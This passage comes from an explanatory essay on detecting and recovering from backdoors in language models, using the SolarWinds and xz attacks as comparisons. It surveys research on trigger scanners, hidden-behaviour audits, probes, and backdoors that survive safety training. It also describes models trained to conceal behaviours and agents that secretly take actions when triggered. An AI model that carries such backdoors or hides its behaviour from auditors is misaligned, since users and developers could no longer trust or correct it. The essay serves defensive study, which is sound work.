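Analysts decompiled SUNBURST, turning the compiled program back into something close to source code. Pearce describes the code as only lightly disguised, and several security companies recovered the hashed names of security programs by hashing guesses until they found matches. Pearce also pointed out a flaw in the backdoor, which changed a setting to disable a security service but never checked that the service had stopped.

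Language models can now do some of this work. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu et al., 2025) describes a system that compares two compiled versions of a program and discards functions that are identical in both. A language model describes each remaining function and rates it from 0 to 10 for sensitive behaviour, such as opening network connections or reading passwords. A model then uses the descriptions of the highest-rated functions to decide whether the update is malicious.

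The researchers tested the system on xz by comparing a clean version of liblzma, 5.4.7, with the backdoored 5.6.0. The comparison produced 79 functions, and both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini placed malicious ones among their five highest-rated. GPT-5 labelled the update malicious whichever model had written the descriptions. GPT-5 mini labelled it malicious when working from GPT-5's descriptions but benign when working from its own, even though it had rated the malicious functions highly.

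This test was favourable because the backdoor had been public for over a year, so the models may have seen analyses of it during training. Udeshi and colleagues also planted three kinds of malware in six open-source programs and made 392 comparisons. At its best setting, GPT-5 mini flagged 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

However, three-quarters of the updates in that test were malicious, a far higher share than normal. The results imply false alarms on about 4 of the 98 clean updates. If one real update in 10,000 were malicious, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 400 false alarms for every malicious update, and the system would still miss about a third of the malicious ones.

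Comparing two versions works for software because most functions do separate jobs and stay the same when a programmer changes another one. This let the researchers narrow a whole library down to 79 functions. In a model, a single training update slightly changes nearly every weight, so comparing two checkpoints gives billions of small differences. Each weight also contributes to many behaviours, and no single weight corresponds to an instruction such as "disable Windows Defender".

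If researchers already know a backdoor's trigger, they can find some of the internal activity that responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not disable a backdoor.

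### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model, no practical test can find every backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approved and refused. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

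Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Call the honest classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h′*. The backdoored classifier checks whether minor details of an application *x*, such as the last digits of the loan amount, contain a valid signature:

- Without a valid signature, *h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*).
- With a valid signature, *h′*(*x*) is the opposite of *h*(*x*).

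A tester who lacks the secret key and can submit applications but not look inside the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, as does much of internet security.

The xz backdoor had a similar lock, which hid it from outside scans but not from analysts who had the file. The first construction likewise gives no guarantee against a tester who can examine the weights.

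The second construction is meant to stay hidden even from a tester who can see all the weights and training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proof covers a simple method called random Fourier features. It assumes that no efficient program can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. If that is true, no efficient test can tell whether the model has the backdoor meaningfully better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result, under a different assumption, for small networks with a single hidden layer.

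An auditor who replayed the training with the attacker's random numbers would therefore get the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier should supply the random numbers instead, or that several parties should generate them together.

The theorem's result for testers with full access covers two simple kinds of classifier, so it does not show that backdoors in language models are undetectable. In both constructions, the attacker controls the training or edits the model directly. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

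Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the answers attached to the training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or normal inputs, can learn it too.

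Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from normal inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be very hard to learn, neither set of models did better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding those is usually the hardest part. It also doesn't cover some forms of poisoning or an insider who can write to the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 method that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. An insider may therefore be able to plant a backdoor that is far harder to analyse than anything an outsider could plant through web pages.

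### Searching for an unknown trigger

In practice, most attackers have probably not used a cryptographic lock, and testers can find some triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text it generates under 510 different settings. This text often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
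2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It tests each string for three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its normal answers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

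Bullwinkel and colleagues did not give the scanner the trigger or the planted behaviour, but they chose a suitable measure of behaviour for each test. For the coding models, the last step counted security flaws, which a tester who did not suspect insecure code might not have measured. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted fixed triggers by fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for much larger models or for triggers that depend on the topic.

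In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), testers had the weights and knew which behaviour they feared, but they did not know the trigger or whether the model had a backdoor. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For example, some stop refusing harmful requests when triggered, and others become negative about a particular person.

Three methods that gradually adjusted a prompt to bring out the feared behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on roughly 150 prompts, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

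That success is weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. Even with the right words on the list, longer triggers would be hard to search for, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a closely related benchmark, also found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but that none reliably revealed the backdoor.

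Some methods examine a model's internals to find the general topic of a trigger instead of its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, and although none of them set off the backdoor, they would give an investigator a useful lead. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports an attempt to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

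### Finding hidden behaviour without a trigger

A subverted model may have no trigger to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

An AI agent then investigated each model. The agent was told that the model had a hidden behaviour but not which one, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

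With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the gains were much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best conversation tools, and one cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

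Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, expect tests of a model's outputs to miss most backdoors and have more hope for examining its internals. The two views are compatible, because many of the behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' models appear in ordinary conversation, while a backdoor with a rare trigger does not. The 58% figure therefore probably overstates how often the agent would find such a backdoor. The main test also can't provide a false-alarm rate, since every model in it had something to find.

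Internal signals look more useful for catching a backdoor when someone uses it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on models that researchers had backdoored for testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the probes worked even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance.

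A probe can only react to a trigger that is in the prompt, so testers who do not know the trigger may never give the probe anything to detect before release. After release, the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor, and a probe running alongside the model could then raise an alarm or block the answer. A developer could therefore use probes to monitor a model that has passed every other test, but their near-perfect score was measured on artificial backdoors and may be lower on a real one.

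### What might give a model's backdoor away

Freund discovered the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins. A backdoor in a model's weights would probably cause no such delay, because the model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the backdoor is active.

The closest equivalent may be a backdoor that goes off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that completely different words could also set one off. An ordinary user might type a partial or alternative trigger by chance and get a bizarre answer.

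Odd test results are another possible clue, as memory errors were with xz. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their poisoned models had unusual scores on a truthfulness test, and that poisoned models could become easier to jailbreak in general. Either sign would justify a closer look, though neither proves tampering.

Other backdoors would be invisible to users. Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that gave the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but also took a hidden action when the trigger was present. Someone would have to check the agent's record of actions to detect it.

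Freund could also compare the new library with an older version, examine the program while it ran and read the source files. Users of a closed model see only its answers, which vary from one attempt to the next, so they can easily mistake a strange answer for an ordinary error.

Having many users does not solve this problem, because few of the people who notice a symptom have the skill, time and access to trace it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that the Linux distribution Gentoo started seeing crashes on the day xz 5.6.0 came out. The crashes seem to have come from a real bug in the new ifunc feature, and the reports did not lead anyone to the backdoor.

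Popular closed models have far more users than xz has developers, but only the company's staff and the outsiders it admits can investigate the weights. If a trigger appears only in one organisation's private code, nobody elsewhere will see it. People would therefore probably notice a careless backdoor in a closed model but miss a targeted one. Open-weight models are easier to investigate because anyone with suitable hardware can scan them.

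Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Users could then compare a suspicious answer with those of other models. They also recommend limiting what a model can reach and monitoring what it does, so that an undetected backdoor can do less damage. Running Orion without internet access protected customers in the same way.

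### How SolarWinds and Debian recovered

On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds attack became public, the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off servers running the affected versions of Orion. SolarWinds removed those versions from its download site and issued clean ones within days. It later switched to a new code-signing certificate and revoked the old one so computers would stop trusting files signed with it.

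Updating Orion did not necessarily remove the intruders. Pearce points out that they no longer needed SUNBURST once they had used it to install another program. The backdoor's shutdown feature was not a permanent fix either, because SUNBURST recorded the order to stop in an ordinary Orion settings file. A patch that overwrote the file but left the backdoor in place could have caused it to try again.

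Debian began its recovery on 28 March 2024, the day Freund sent his private warning. It replaced xz 5.6.1 with the older version 5.4.5 but named the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". Users' computers normally install an update only if its version number is higher than the installed one, so with this name they installed the older code as an upgrade.

Two days later, Debian began reinstalling its build machines with its stable release, which had never included the backdoor. The *Timeline* suggests that Debian may have worried that the malware had escaped from the isolated environment where it builds packages. Arch Linux kept version 5.6.1 but began building it directly from the repository.

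Debian's choice of xz 5.4.5 involved some risk, because Jia Tan was already publishing xz releases when that version came out. Debian had to judge that the malicious changes had started later. A version from before Jia Tan's first patch would have been safer but would have lacked more than two years of improvements. A model developer choosing an old checkpoint has to make the same kind of judgement.

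### Withdrawing the model

The developer's first step is to stop serving the model and keep its weights and logs for investigators. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can do this quickly. If it has published the weights, it can warn users and revoke its signature, but it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded.

Withdrawing a model also does not remove the output it has already produced. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a subverted coding model, nobody discovers the backdoor for nine months. By then, government and industry can no longer tell safe code from tampered code and have to rewrite years of work. Any later model trained on the first one's output is also suspect, because it may have picked up the same behaviour.

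### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 accelerators, saves a checkpoint at the end of each day, and discovers a backdoor after the run. If the tampering could have happened as early as day *d*, the last safe checkpoint is from the end of day *d* − 1, and the company has to repeat 91 − *d* days of training.

| What investigators know | Last safe checkpoint | Days to repeat | Share of the run | Accelerator-hours |
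|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happened during fine-tuning, after the run | End of day 90 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| It happened on day 70 | End of day 69 | 21 | 23% | 5.0 million |
| It happened on day 70, but the company kept only weekly checkpoints | End of day 63 | 27 | 30% | 6.5 million |
| It happened between day 40 and day 70 | End of day 39 | 51 | 57% | 12.2 million |
| It could have happened at any time | None | 90 | 100% | 21.6 million |

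If the tampering happened on day 70 but investigators can only narrow it down to a month, the company throws away 30 days of good training, or 7.2 million accelerator-hours. Replaying those 30 days could establish the date, but would take as much compute as training them again. Using a signed log that shows a mismatched file on day 70 would take far less.

Once investigators know the trigger, they can also try it on the stored checkpoints. If the behaviour persists once it appears, they can find the first of 90 checkpoints that shows it in about seven tests, by halving the range each time. They should go back further than that checkpoint, because the model may have needed several days of poisoned training to learn the behaviour.

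Returning to an earlier checkpoint is harder when the training data was poisoned. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the 90 days, there is a 94% chance that the model read at least one on the first day, so hardly any checkpoint would be completely clean. The company could return to a checkpoint from before the model had read many of them, since 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But it would be relying on a result from much smaller models, for a backdoor that made them produce gibberish.

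### Removing the behaviour by further training

Further training takes less compute than repeating weeks of a run, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived three kinds of standard safety training: training on good example answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to behave badly in response. In the experiment, this may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would make developers less likely to find a backdoor by accident.

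Later results are mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned a wide range of backdoored agents on other data. This erased some backdoors and weakened others, but some survived intact and some were "rerouted" instead of removed. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites better results for targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out a harmful behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. In the models tested, this removed backdoors more effectively, even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

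There are also theoretical reasons for caution. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further gradient-based training.

Even when further training removes a backdoor, the developer may be unable to confirm it. Investigators who know the trigger can check that it no longer has any effect, but the attacker may have planted a second one. If they don't know the trigger, a model without a backdoor and a model with a dormant one can give the same test results. Further training is therefore a reasonable precaution after returning to a clean checkpoint, but a poor substitute for returning to one.

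### Training again from the start

If the company cannot trust any checkpoint, it has to repeat the whole run. In the example, this takes 21.6 million accelerator-hours, plus the time to prepare the data again and repeat the post-training.

Before retraining the model, the company has to find out how the attacker got in. A new run on the same poisoned data, or on a cluster the attacker can still access, could produce another backdoored model.
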